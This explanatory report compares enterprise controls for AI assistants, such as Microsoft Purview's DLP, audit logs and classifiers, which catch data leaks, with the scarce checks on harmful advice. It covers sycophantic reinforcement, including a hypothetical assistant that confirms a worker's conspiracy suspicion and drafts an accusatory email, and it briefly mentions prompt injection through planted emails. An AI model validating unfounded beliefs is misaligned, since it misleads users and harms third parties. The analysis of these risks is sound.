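# Why enterprise AI controls favour measurable leaks over harmful advice

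## Leaks, harmful advice and the tools companies use to control AI

A workplace AI assistant is a chat program that an organisation buys for its staff. It uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and the enterprise edition of Anthropic's Claude. Staff use them to draft letters, summarise files, answer customers and get advice on what to do.

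Such a chat can go wrong in two ways. Data can leak, meaning that it reaches a person or system not authorised to have it. The assistant can also give harmful advice, meaning an answer that predictably leaves someone who relies on it, or others, worse off than a competent answer would. Companies had software against leaks before they had AI assistants, and they have extended it to cover the new tools. Checks on the advice seem much rarer. Whether that imbalance is a mistake depends partly on which of these harms anyone can count.

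### How a workplace assistant is set up

Each chat involves two organisations. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, builds and runs the AI model. The employer buys the assistant for its staff and sets its controls. EU law calls the employer a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as any body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.

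In Microsoft's account of Copilot's architecture, an employee types a prompt in an app such as Word. Copilot searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material and adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and returns the model's reply to the app. Copilot can open only what the employee has permission to open.

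The employer's administrators set those permissions through access control, the rules on which people and programs may open which data or take which actions. The *access control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers privileges held by a user, a program or a process, which includes an assistant that fetches files for somebody. Old mistakes in the rules also do more damage than they used to. Microsoft warns that AI amplifies the risk of oversharing because it surfaces content so quickly. A salary file that everyone could open but nobody had found may now turn up in an answer.

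Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data in text or files, then warns the user, blocks the action or logs it. For example, it may stop an employee from pasting credit card numbers into a public chatbot.

Some records hold the text of a chat, while others hold only telemetry, meaning automatically recorded facts about use, such as the chat's time, length and user rating. Copilot prompts and responses go into an audit log, and a copy is kept in the employee's mailbox, where the employer's investigators can search for it. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT Enterprise. Only the owner of the company's workspace can grant access to the messages, and the log platform holds data for 30 days, so an employer that wants a longer record has to keep downloading it. An employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but an authorised reviewer can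 still read it through the compliance logs.

The provider runs its own checks. Microsoft says Copilot Chat coordinates "Responsible AI safety checks" while processing each request.

All of this assumes that staff use the tool their employer bought. When they use AI tools or accounts the employer has not approved, known as shadow AI, the employer may be unable to set permissions or read logs. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes how employees of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded personal data of citizens and colleagues to public AI tools, out of ignorance and convenience rather than malice. The scope and impact were unclear.

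### Three kinds of harmful advice

A factual error is the simplest kind of harmful advice. A payroll clerk asks when a tax filing is due, the assistant gives the wrong date, and the company files late and pays a penalty. If the assistant had given the right date and the government had then moved the deadline, the company would have paid the same penalty, but the advice would have been reasonable. Because the definition of harmful advice includes the word "predictably", a reviewer should judge advice by what a competent adviser could have known at the time rather than by the outcome.

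Advice can be unsafe even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a warehouse supervisor asks for the quickest way to clear a jammed conveyor belt, and the assistant tells him to reach in while the motor is running. That may well be the quickest way, but the advice is bad because of the risk it accepts, even if he is not hurt. Telling him to cut the power and lock the switch would be sound advice, even if a faulty switch led to an injury.

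Harmful reinforcement is harmful advice that confirms or strengthens a mistaken belief or bad plan the user already has, often over many turns. For example, a manager who has convinced himself that demand will double asks an assistant to help him make the case for a second warehouse. Over several weeks, the assistant improves the argument but never asks about the sales figures. If the assistant had checked the figures and found that they supported him, its agreement would have been reasonable, even if demand then failed to double. Cheng (2025) describes this danger in personal matters, where unwarranted affirmation can strengthen maladaptive beliefs and let people act on a selective reading of what happened to them.

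The best evidence of what this looks like in practice comes from a provider's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for, among other things, exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, and found that severe cases were rare. In such exchanges, Claude had more often validated something the user already believed than invented a falsehood. Fact-checking Claude's statements one by one could therefore miss most of the problem.

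Harmful reinforcement overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, but it refers to harm done to a person rather than a disposition of the model. A flattering model does no such harm to a user who happens to be right. Affirmation can also be welcome. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions and found that people who face trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often seek out an affirming assistant for emotional support.

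### Searching a large number of chats

Employers can't read everything their employees type, but they can use a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories such as "contains a card number" or "endorses a delusion". They can also run a sampling audit, in which people review a selection of chats to estimate how often something happens.

Four numbers describe how well such a search works, and people often confuse them. Prevalence is the share of all chats that are harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful chats that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless chats that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are harmful.

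A made-up example shows how these measures fit together. Suppose 50 of 10,000 chats are harmful, a prevalence of 0.5%. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% finds 40 of the 50. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless chats. Only 40 of the 239 flags are correct, so precision is about 17% and roughly five flags in six are false alarms.

All of these figures depend on someone being able to tell which chats are truly harmful, which is a much safer assumption for card numbers than for advice.

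### Four tests and one invented chat

A harm is easy to measure when people agree on its definition, a person or program can detect it when it happens, a reviewer can check that finding, and someone can trace a loss to it. Two harms in the same chat can differ widely on these criteria, as a hypothetical case shows.

Marta manages customer accounts. Her employer lets staff use its AI assistant for drafting and summarising but bars them from entering customer records. She pastes in a list of 400 customers, with names, addresses and phone numbers, and asks the assistant to sort them by region. Later in the same chat, she mentions two colleagues who met one of her clients without her and stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen. She asks whether they are plotting against her. The assistant says they are, adds that the pattern looks deliberate, and drafts an email to her manager that accuses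 both of them by name.

A leak is fairly well defined. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, quotes the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. NIST's *Privacy Breach* entry also covers an authorised user who opens data for an unauthorised purpose. The definitions differ on borderline cases, but Marta's paste is not one of them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), a warning from the Dutch data protection authority, treats it as a data leak when employees enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules. It reports a case much like Marta's, in which a worker at a telecommunications company entered a file that included customer addresses. If the company's policy had allowed the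 chatbot, the authority would not have called this a breach, though such use is often still unlawful. The employer's own written policy therefore largely determines what counts as a leak, and the employer can check an incident against it afterwards.

The leak is also fairly easy to see. Phone numbers and addresses have regular formats that software can recognise as she pastes them, and the prompt stays in the log for anyone who looks later. A reviewer can check the verdict by comparing the pasted rows with the customer database, and a second reviewer will get the same answer.

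A traceable loss is the hardest part of a leak to establish. Perhaps the provider stores the list for a few weeks, nobody reads it, and no customer is ever harmed. But the EDPB lists loss of control over personal data among the kinds of damage a breach can cause, alongside fraud and identity theft. That is partly a legal convention, but it lets the employer count the 400 people whose data left its control as affected.

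"Harmful advice" is hard to define because it depends on what a competent answer would have been, and reviewers will differ on that. Sycophancy, the closest thing researchers have tried to measure, is no better defined. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a fragmented construct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that studies have applied the word to agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting a user's politics and failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that none of the measurement methods it reviewed assessed how people perceive the behaviour, even though the word refers to winning human approval.

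A careful written scale helps up to a point. Sharma and colleagues graded the potential for distorted beliefs in four steps. Failing to correct a minor factual error is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. The grade for Marta's chat depends on whether her suspicion is questionable, delusional or correct, which the transcript does not show.

Nothing in the chat would have seemed unusual at the time. The assistant wrote polite, fluent English and gave Marta the answer she was hoping for. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it occurs, citing Noshin and colleagues. The Reddit study is slightly more hopeful, because it found users who detected sycophancy by putting the same question to a rival tool or by testing the assistant's answers for consistency.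 But these are deliberate experiments, and people who discuss an assistant's flattery online have already noticed it. Marta has no reason to start testing, because she has just been told she is right.

Checking the verdict is even harder, because it depends on what two other people are thinking. Sharma and colleagues found that the mental states of third parties were the most common subject of potential distortion. In one group of severe cases, the assistant treated mundane events, including ordinary workplace interactions, as proof of a conspiracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition of sycophancy as a preference for answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones, which can be applied only when somebody knows the truth.

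There are two ways round this, both with limits. A reviewer can leave aside whether the colleagues are plotting and judge only whether Marta's evidence justified saying so. One meeting and one silence clearly did not. Most reviewers would agree, but real chats are usually subtler than this crude example. The other way is to compare the model's answers with and without the user's slant. Jiang and colleagues asked a model neutral questions about whether everyday choices were good or bad, repeating each question 30 times, and kept the topics on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. They then opened a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference and gave no new argument. If the model changed sides, they counted the answer as sycophantic. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it detects deference, which may or may not do harm, and it needs a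 neutral version of the question. Marta's slant is in the story she tells, so only someone who knew the office could write a neutral version.

Suppose she sends the email, her manager stops trusting her, and half a year later one of the colleagues resigns. These losses would be hard to trace to the assistant, because she might have written something similar on her own or complained over lunch. Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty and mostly measured only the potential for harm. They did find users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later returned to the chat to express regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Users who never return leave no such evidence, so the researchers regard their counts of realised harm as a probable lower bound.

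### Leaks that nobody can count, and advice that anyone can check

Some harmful advice passes every test of measurability. If the assistant tells a personnel officer that an employee's notice period is one month when it is three in the contract, anyone can check the contract, and the mistake costs two months' pay. Factual errors about documents the company holds are often this easy to measure. Unsafe recommendations are nearly as measurable when there is a written safety rule to compare them with. Harmful reinforcement is the least measurable kind of harmful advice.

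Some leaks, however, are very hard to measure. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) guide *How to prevent a data breach* gives the example of an employee who leaves a USB stick with customer data on a train. The company may know exactly what was on the stick but never learn whether anyone read it. Misuse by insiders is hard to detect for a different reason. If a recruiter who is authorised to open salary files looks up a friend's pay, that is a breach by NIST's definition, but the log shows only that she opened a file she was allowed to open, not why she opened it.

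A paraphrased trade secret is harder to detect. Suppose an engineer who wants to improve a coating process describes it to a public chatbot in his own words, including the approximate temperature, the order of the steps and what to avoid. This is a leak, but he pastes no file and his text contains no label, account number or code name, so a program that searches for known patterns has nothing to match. A classifier would have to know which facts about coatings the company keeps secret. Checking its verdict takes a specialist, who must judge how much of the secret the description reveals, and two specialists could disagree. If a competitor brings out a similar coating two years later, it may have learned the method from the chatbot, from a former employee or from its own laboratory. The employer's software would have caught Marta's list of addresses but missed this description, though the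 recipe may be worth far more.

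## What the documentation of workplace AI products covers

Software could catch Marta's list because somebody had specified in advance what addresses and phone numbers look like. Vendors' documentation explains how such checks work and is good evidence of what an employer can switch on. The most detailed example here is Microsoft Purview, a suite of security and compliance tools that Microsoft offers for Copilot and for rival assistants an employer connects, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise.

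### Checking a prompt for a card number

DLP software uses written definitions of sensitive data. Microsoft's *Credit card number* definition starts with a run of 14 to 19 digits that could belong to one of the major card brands.

Many order numbers and tracking codes are just as long, so the software then applies the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic test that valid card numbers pass. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In the dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2s, for a sum of 22. The other eight digits add 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

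About one in ten random strings of digits passes this test by chance, so the software also looks at the surrounding text. It reports a match with high confidence if it finds an expiry date or a phrase such as "credit card" within 300 characters, and with low confidence otherwise. The phrases it looks for include "reference number" and "transaction number", so it can report an order reference that happens to pass the test as a card number with high confidence.

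The dummy number passes the arithmetic check, but the built-in definition ignores numbers that banks reserve for testing. An employer that writes its own definition may have to exclude test numbers by hand. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* uses the dummy number as its example. Microsoft has also announced an enhanced version of the built-in definition, so the details may change.

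A match does nothing until an administrator attaches an action to it. Microsoft offers two actions for text in a Copilot prompt. The stricter one stops Copilot from answering and shows the employee a message that the request contains information the organisation has blocked. The milder one lets Copilot answer from the company's own data but stops it from searching the web.

For stored files and emails, the software instead checks the sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule has attached. If the policy bars that label, Copilot may still list the file among its citations but can't use the contents. The rule covers emails sent since the start of 2025 and files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but not calendar invitations.

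The prompt check also doesn't scan files that an employee uploads with a prompt. A rule about addresses could have stopped Marta's paste, but it would have missed the same 400 customers in an attached spreadsheet. A separate control can block files by label, as Microsoft notes, but only if somebody has labelled the spreadsheet.

Some employers will want to see what a rule catches before they let it block prompts. When Microsoft (2025) announced the prompt check, it supplied a default policy in simulation mode, which records matches without blocking them. Administrators who wanted to block prompts had to create their own policy.

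### Permissions, logs and risk scores

Copilot inherits the employee's permissions, but encryption can narrow them. If a label encrypts a file, Copilot can use the text only when the employee has the right to both view and extract it. A manager might therefore be able to read a board paper but not have Copilot summarise it. When Copilot in Word drafts a document from a confidential file, Microsoft applies the file's label to the draft, although the user can normally change the label.

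Audit logs help an employer reconstruct what happened by recording who used Copilot, when and where, and which files Copilot opened to produce its answer, according to Microsoft. For assistants that a company builds in Copilot Studio, the log holds only an identifier for the conversation, and a separate Microsoft tool attempts to retrieve the text. From the log alone, an investigator could learn that an assistant had opened a salary file, but not what it then advised the employee to do.

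Insider Risk Management, another part of Purview, gives individual employees a risk score based on actions such as copying files to a personal cloud account. Scoring begins only after a triggering event, such as an HR system reporting an employee's leaving date. All signals are off by default, and administrators choose which ones count. For AI chats, Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2024) mentions prompts that contain sensitive information or "risky intent", and answers that draw on sensitive files.

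An employer can add serious data loss prevention (DLP) alerts to the score, but Microsoft counts only those from email and cloud storage. It excludes DLP matches in Copilot by design.

Some of the signals concern an employee's state of mind. Purview can check for emotional outbursts, bullying and an inability to take criticism, on the theory that unhappy staff may sabotage company property or leak information. The score measures the danger the employee poses to the company, though an employer might also learn from the signals that the person is struggling. None of these signals depends on whether an assistant has been giving the employee bad advice.

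### Seventeen classifiers, none for bad advice

Purview's Communication Compliance tool examines Copilot's responses as well as what employees type. It searches messages for breaches of law or company policy and passes them to a human reviewer. Employers can have it look for the same kinds of sensitive data as DLP, or for words on their own list. They can also use classifiers, and Microsoft listed seventeen for text in February 2026, which fall into five rough groups.

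| Concern | Classifiers |
|---|---|
| Offensive, threatening, sexual or violent language | Discrimination, harassment, hate, profanity, sexual, threat, violence |
| Danger to oneself | Self-harm |
| Business conduct and financial regulation | Corporate sabotage, customer complaints, gifts and entertainment, money laundering, regulatory collusion, stock manipulation |
| Confidential information | Unauthorised disclosure |
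| Risks specific to AI | Prompt Shield, protected material |

Prompt Shield checks for prompt injection, which is input worded to make the model break its own rules. The protected material classifier checks for known text that may be under copyright.

None of the seventeen classifiers measures whether advice is sound. The stock manipulation classifier comes closest because it covers recommendations to buy, sell or hold a share, but it is meant to detect attempts to move the price. If Copilot told a finance director to put the company's entire cash reserve into one honest firm, the advice would be reckless but would involve no manipulation for the classifier to detect.

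The self-harm classifier is more relevant to the user's welfare. It runs on Copilot chats and could alert a reviewer to an employee in danger. But it flags chats by subject, looking for language about people injuring or killing themselves, so the reviewer still has to read the chat to find out whether Copilot responded well.

The ready-made Copilot policy includes only Prompt Shield and protected material. Self-harm detection is part of a template for Teams and Viva Engage, Microsoft's chat and social networking tools for staff, so an administrator has to add it to a Copilot policy. Staff can report inappropriate Teams and Viva Engage messages to their employer's reviewers, but they can't report Copilot's answers this way.

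Without the customer list, Marta's chat would probably get past all seventeen. Her question contains no threat. The email to her manager is polite, and the harassment classifier detects offensive content about race, colour, religion or national origin. Purview has no category for the assistant's mistake, which was to treat a silence in the kitchen as proof of a plot.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an employer could build the missing classifier. One passage rules out custom trainable classifiers in Communication Compliance, and another says an employer must configure them separately before using them. An employer can write a keyword list instead, but it's hard to think of words that appear in bad advice and not in good advice.

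Microsoft made many changes to Purview between March and June 2026 but did not add a classifier for unsound advice. Two additions are loosely relevant. One, still in preview in June, lets an employer stop Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the company. An outsider could hide instructions in such an email, so the restriction may prevent some bad answers, but only those caused by an attacker. The other, custom examinations, is part of Data Security Investigations, a tool for studying material after an incident. An investigator writes a prompt, and an AI applies it to the collected files. An investigator could presumably use this to find reckless recommendations, but the tool is normally used to find exposed passwords and personal data, and the investigator would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

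### Drawing a random sample

One setting in Communication Compliance could be used to check advice without a new classifier. Administrators can set a "review percentage", and the software picks a random sample of that size from the messages that meet the policy's conditions. Microsoft intends this to reduce how much reviewers have to read. Its templates for sensitive information and financial regulation send 10% of matches to reviewers, while the Copilot template sends all of them.

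A policy's conditions matter more than its sampling percentage. If a policy is set to detect threats, a 10% sample is a sample of apparent threats and contains almost no information about the quality of ordinary advice. But an administrator can leave the conditions blank, and Microsoft suggests doing so, with the percentage at 100%, for employers that want a general sense of how staff use AI. An employer that left the conditions blank and chose 1% would have the beginnings of a sampling audit, because the sample would be drawn from all interactions, including those with errors that no classifier recognises.

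Reviewing every message soon becomes impractical, because a review policy switches off automatically once it has stored 100 gigabytes or a million messages. If 5,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day and each prompt gets one answer, a policy that captured everything would store 200,000 messages a day and reach the million-message limit in five working days.

A small sample has a different drawback, because Purview lists prompts and answers as separate items. If the software also samples them separately, a 10% sample would include both halves of an exchange only 1% of the time, and a reviewer could see a sensible-looking answer without its question. This matters little in a search for card numbers, but harmful reinforcement can take weeks to develop, and the manager planning a second warehouse might seem reasonable in any single message. A proper audit would have to sample whole conversations,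 or at least let the reviewer open the rest of the conversation.

Purview's eDiscovery tool, which lawyers use to search stored messages for evidence, may be better suited to this. It can search Copilot chats, and in March 2026 Microsoft added an option to draw a statistically representative sample of the results. An employer would still have to work out how many chats a reviewer needs to read and whether reading them is lawful.

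The reviewer would also need different instructions. Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* explains that reviewers in Communication Compliance can tag an item as compliant, noncompliant or questionable. These labels suit rule violations. If Copilot tells a payroll clerk the wrong filing date, nobody has broken a rule, and the reviewer will notice the error only if he knows the right date. The sampling tool can show a reviewer the answer, but the employer has to find one who knows enough to judge it.

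### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI leaves most of the searching to other companies' software. Its Compliance Platform, for Enterprise and Edu customers, supplies logs and metadata from the employer's ChatGPT workspace. Some come as a log of events that the system adds to but nobody can edit. Others come from a query that returns the workspace's current state. OpenAI expects customers to feed this material into DLP programs, eDiscovery tools or the systems that security teams use to spot attacks. It advertises 13 ready-made integrations, all from eDiscovery and DLP companies.

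Once an employer has the text, it can run any program on it, including one that looks for sycophancy, though the accuracy of such programs is a separate question. The employer would have to build or buy that program separately, whereas it can connect a DLP product almost at once.

Anthropic offers Claude Enterprise customers a Compliance API with a similar purpose, and Google Workspace administrators can search staff conversations with Gemini in Vault, Google's archive for legal and compliance work. Employers can also connect Claude to Purview through a preview Microsoft introduced in May 2026, which shows who used Claude, when, and what kinds of content were involved. Microsoft charges for usage when an employer uses Communication Compliance to monitor AI applications outside Microsoft 365, but not when it monitors Microsoft 365 Copilot. That gives an employer with several assistants some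 reason to monitor only Copilot.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a safety feature that OpenAI offers for personal accounts but does not enable in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu. The feature lets an adult nominate another adult who can check on them in a crisis. If automated monitoring suggests that the user may be at serious risk of suicide, trained staff may review the conversation. If they agree that the situation looks serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but none of the chat.

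An employee who confides in ChatGPT may thus have this safeguard on a personal account but not on the company's. OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion. Plausible reasons are that the employer controls the workspace and that messaging an employee's sister about something typed into a company system raises questions about who may disclose what. The exclusion is also limited evidence about the advice ChatGPT gives. Trusted contact responds to signs that the user is in danger, whether ChatGPT has answered well or badly, and its absence doesn't mean that the model treats a suicidal employee differently from any other user. Nor does it show that company accounts lack OpenAI's other consumer safeguards. One of these, parental controls, is for teenagers and would seldom matter in an office.

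### Filters, groundedness and automated reasoning

Vendors do some checking of answers. Microsoft's Copilot has a content filter, on by default, that blocks harmful content in both prompts and replies. An administrator can give chosen staff a switch that turns the filter off for the length of a conversation, for work such as criminal investigation, legal review or social work. Defences against prompt injection, copyright problems and biological threats stay on even when the filter is off.

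That switch reflects the limits of filtering. A social worker who asks how to talk to an abused child needs a frank answer, and a filter that blocks the subject makes the advice worse. A courteous reply that gives the wrong notice period, meanwhile, contains nothing the filter is designed to block.

Groundedness checks are a more serious attempt to catch wrong answers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all sold them to developers who build their own AI applications. The developer supplies the assistant's answer and the documents it should be based on. The check looks for statements that the documents don't support, and the application can then block the answer, flag it or have the model try again. If the assistant tells a personnel officer that an employee's notice period is one month, but the contract sets it at three, the check should catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. Groundedness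 checks do test the content of advice, and they may be all an employer needs to catch factual errors about company documents.

But the check doesn't test whether the documents themselves are correct. If the application retrieves a contract that the company replaced last year, an answer that repeats the old notice period is grounded but wrong. The problem is subtler when the manager who wants a second warehouse gives the assistant his own forecast, in which demand doubles, and asks for a memo to the board. The assistant reports the forecast accurately, so every figure in the memo has a source, but the plan is no better because that source is the manager's own forecast.

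Marta's chat is less clear-cut. If a developer treated her story as the source document, the check might well flag the claim that her colleagues were plotting, since she reported only a meeting and a silence. That warning would be useful, but ordinary advice also goes beyond what the user has said. A check strict enough to catch the accusation might also flag a good suggestion such as "Ask them about it before you write to your manager", which isn't in her story either.

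Automated reasoning checks compare an answer with rules rather than passages of text. Amazon sells them through Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. The developer supplies a policy document, which the software turns into formal logic for a person to review. A language model then translates each of the assistant's answers into the same notation, and a separate program checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

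For example, a company might grant study leave to full-time staff with at least twelve months' service, and its assistant might tell a full-time employee with eight months' service that she qualifies. If the rule says that people qualify *if and only if* they meet both conditions, the answer contradicts the rule and fails the check. If a reviewer mistakenly approved the rule with a plain *if*, the rule guarantees leave to people who meet both conditions but doesn't deny it to anyone else, so the answer is unproved rather than false.

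When the rules are right, this method is stricter than a groundedness check because its final step applies logic instead of relying on a model's output. The translation into logic remains a weak point, since a model can misread an ambiguous sentence. Most decisions also depend on more than entitlement. The check could correctly confirm that an employee may take six months of unpaid study leave, but it couldn't detect that she would miss her mortgage payments unless someone had written a rule covering them.

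Given these tools, the claim that nobody checks advice is too strong. An employer that builds its own assistant for payroll questions can test the answers against its contracts and leave rules. Checking is harder for an employer that buys Copilot for general use. None of the eleven Purview capabilities that Microsoft lists for Copilot checks groundedness or reasoning, and because employees can ask Copilot about anything, it would be difficult to say what such a check should compare an answer with.

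### What employers actually turn on

Documentation doesn't show how many employers use these features. A company may own Purview but leave every insider-risk signal off, which is the default. It may run DLP in simulation mode for a year and never read the results. In Communication Compliance, even an active policy depends on people, because Microsoft takes no automatic action until an investigator has reviewed the message. The classifiers support only twelve languages and, according to Microsoft, miss some messages they should flag and raise false alarms.

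The lack of a feature for checking AI advice in a vendor's list doesn't mean that a company leaves the advice unchecked. A law firm may have a partner read every contract that an associate drafts with Copilot, and an engineering company may require a second signature on any calculation. These checks are possibly better than any that a classifier could offer, but they wouldn't appear in the vendor's list.

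## What laws and standards treat as a failure

A law firm that has a partner check every contract an associate drafts with AI protects itself as well as its client, since a client who loses money through a bad contract may sue. An employer may have to report a leak within days of learning about it, even if nobody loses money or ever misuses the data.

### The 72-hour rule and its American counterparts

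The GDPR requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. According to Mondaq, the duty applies unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach, including those it does not report.

Suppose a DLP alert about Marta's 400 customers reaches her employer's security team at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The team has until 4 p.m. on Monday to assess the risk and, if necessary, report the leak. It might reasonably conclude that the risk is slight, because the provider holds the list under contract and nobody else has seen it. The paste would still go into the breach record, even if no customer could show a loss.

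Under the GDPR, failing to report a breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for violations of the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping data confidential. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximums are €40 million and €80 million. A regulator would be very unlikely to impose fines close to these amounts over one pasted list, but they are large enough for a board to notice.

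The European Commission proposed relaxing the reporting rule in November 2025. An organisation would have to notify the authority only when the risk to people is high, and would have 96 hours to do it. Europe's data protection authorities supported both changes, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. In July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). If it passes, Marta's employer would probably not have to report anything.

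The United States has no general federal law on personal data breaches, but every state has its own. California tightened its law with SB 446, signed in 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), which generally gives companies 30 days to notify customers.

A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, also requires listed companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would care about it. A leak of one list of 400 customers would hardly qualify. The loss from a second warehouse built on bad advice wouldn't qualify either, however large, because bad advice isn't a cybersecurity incident. The loss might appear in the accounts, but the rule wouldn't require the company to disclose that an assistant had spent weeks improving the case for building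 the warehouse.

### What a claimant has to prove about advice

No comparable deadline applies when an assistant gives bad advice. Anyone harmed by it usually has to bring a claim, most often for negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. If the harm comes from a careless false statement, common-law courts call the claim negligent misrepresentation.

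The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

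The tribunal listed five things a claimant must prove, and Moffatt proved all five. If Marta sued over the accusation she sent to her manager, she would struggle to prove most of them.

| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a duty of care | An airline owes one to its customers | Unclear whether the employer or the provider owes one for this advice |
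| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot | Depends on what two colleagues were thinking |
| The defendant was careless | The airline took too little care over accuracy | Needs evidence about how somebody tested the assistant |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt booked the same day and applied within a week | The assistant had heard only her side of the story |
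| That reliance caused a loss | The difference between two fares | Lost trust, which may have other causes |

The last two requirements exist because a false statement of this kind does no damage until someone acts on it. Without them, Air Canada might have owed money to everyone who read the chatbot's answer, including people who never flew.

Moffatt had unusually good evidence. A screenshot preserved the chatbot's words, and an Air Canada representative had admitted by email that they were misleading. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice at the full fare. It could then calculate the loss by subtracting the C$979.48 the flights should have cost from the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid, which left C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

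Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision is less helpful to an employer that wants to know how much checking is enough. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without considering any particular test or audit.

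Moffatt was also a customer, whereas a workplace assistant mostly advises the employer's own staff. If a payroll clerk files late because the assistant gave the wrong date, the employer pays the penalty. It could try to recover the money from the assistant's provider, but their contract may limit what the provider owes.

Advice can affect people outside the company when staff pass it on. If an accountant claims the wrong tax relief for a client because an AI assistant suggested it, the accountant is in much the same position as one who misread the rules. Under professional liability law, the accountant's work has to meet the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and the client still has to prove that the mistake caused a loss.

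### Rulings and claims since Moffatt

More than two years later, commentators still start with Moffatt. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats it as the point when companies' legal exposure became clear. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha use it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026) to ask whether a company can be responsible for misleading a customer through a chatbot.

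A German ruling goes further in one respect. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable on 9 June 2026 for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

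The false claims were about the publishers, who hadn't acted on the summaries, so their case didn't depend on reliance the way Moffatt's did. Marta's two colleagues are in a somewhat similar position, since the assistant accused them of plotting. But Google showed its summaries to the public, while only Marta saw the assistant's accusation until she sent it to her manager under her own name.

Causation can be hard to prove even when the injury is severe. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. To win damages, he will presumably have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

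Judges can act much faster when the bad output is in a document filed with the court. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings. The judge barred the California lawyer responsible from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. A court can impose such a penalty without a client first proving a loss. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, so a false citation is about as easy to prove as a pasted phone number.

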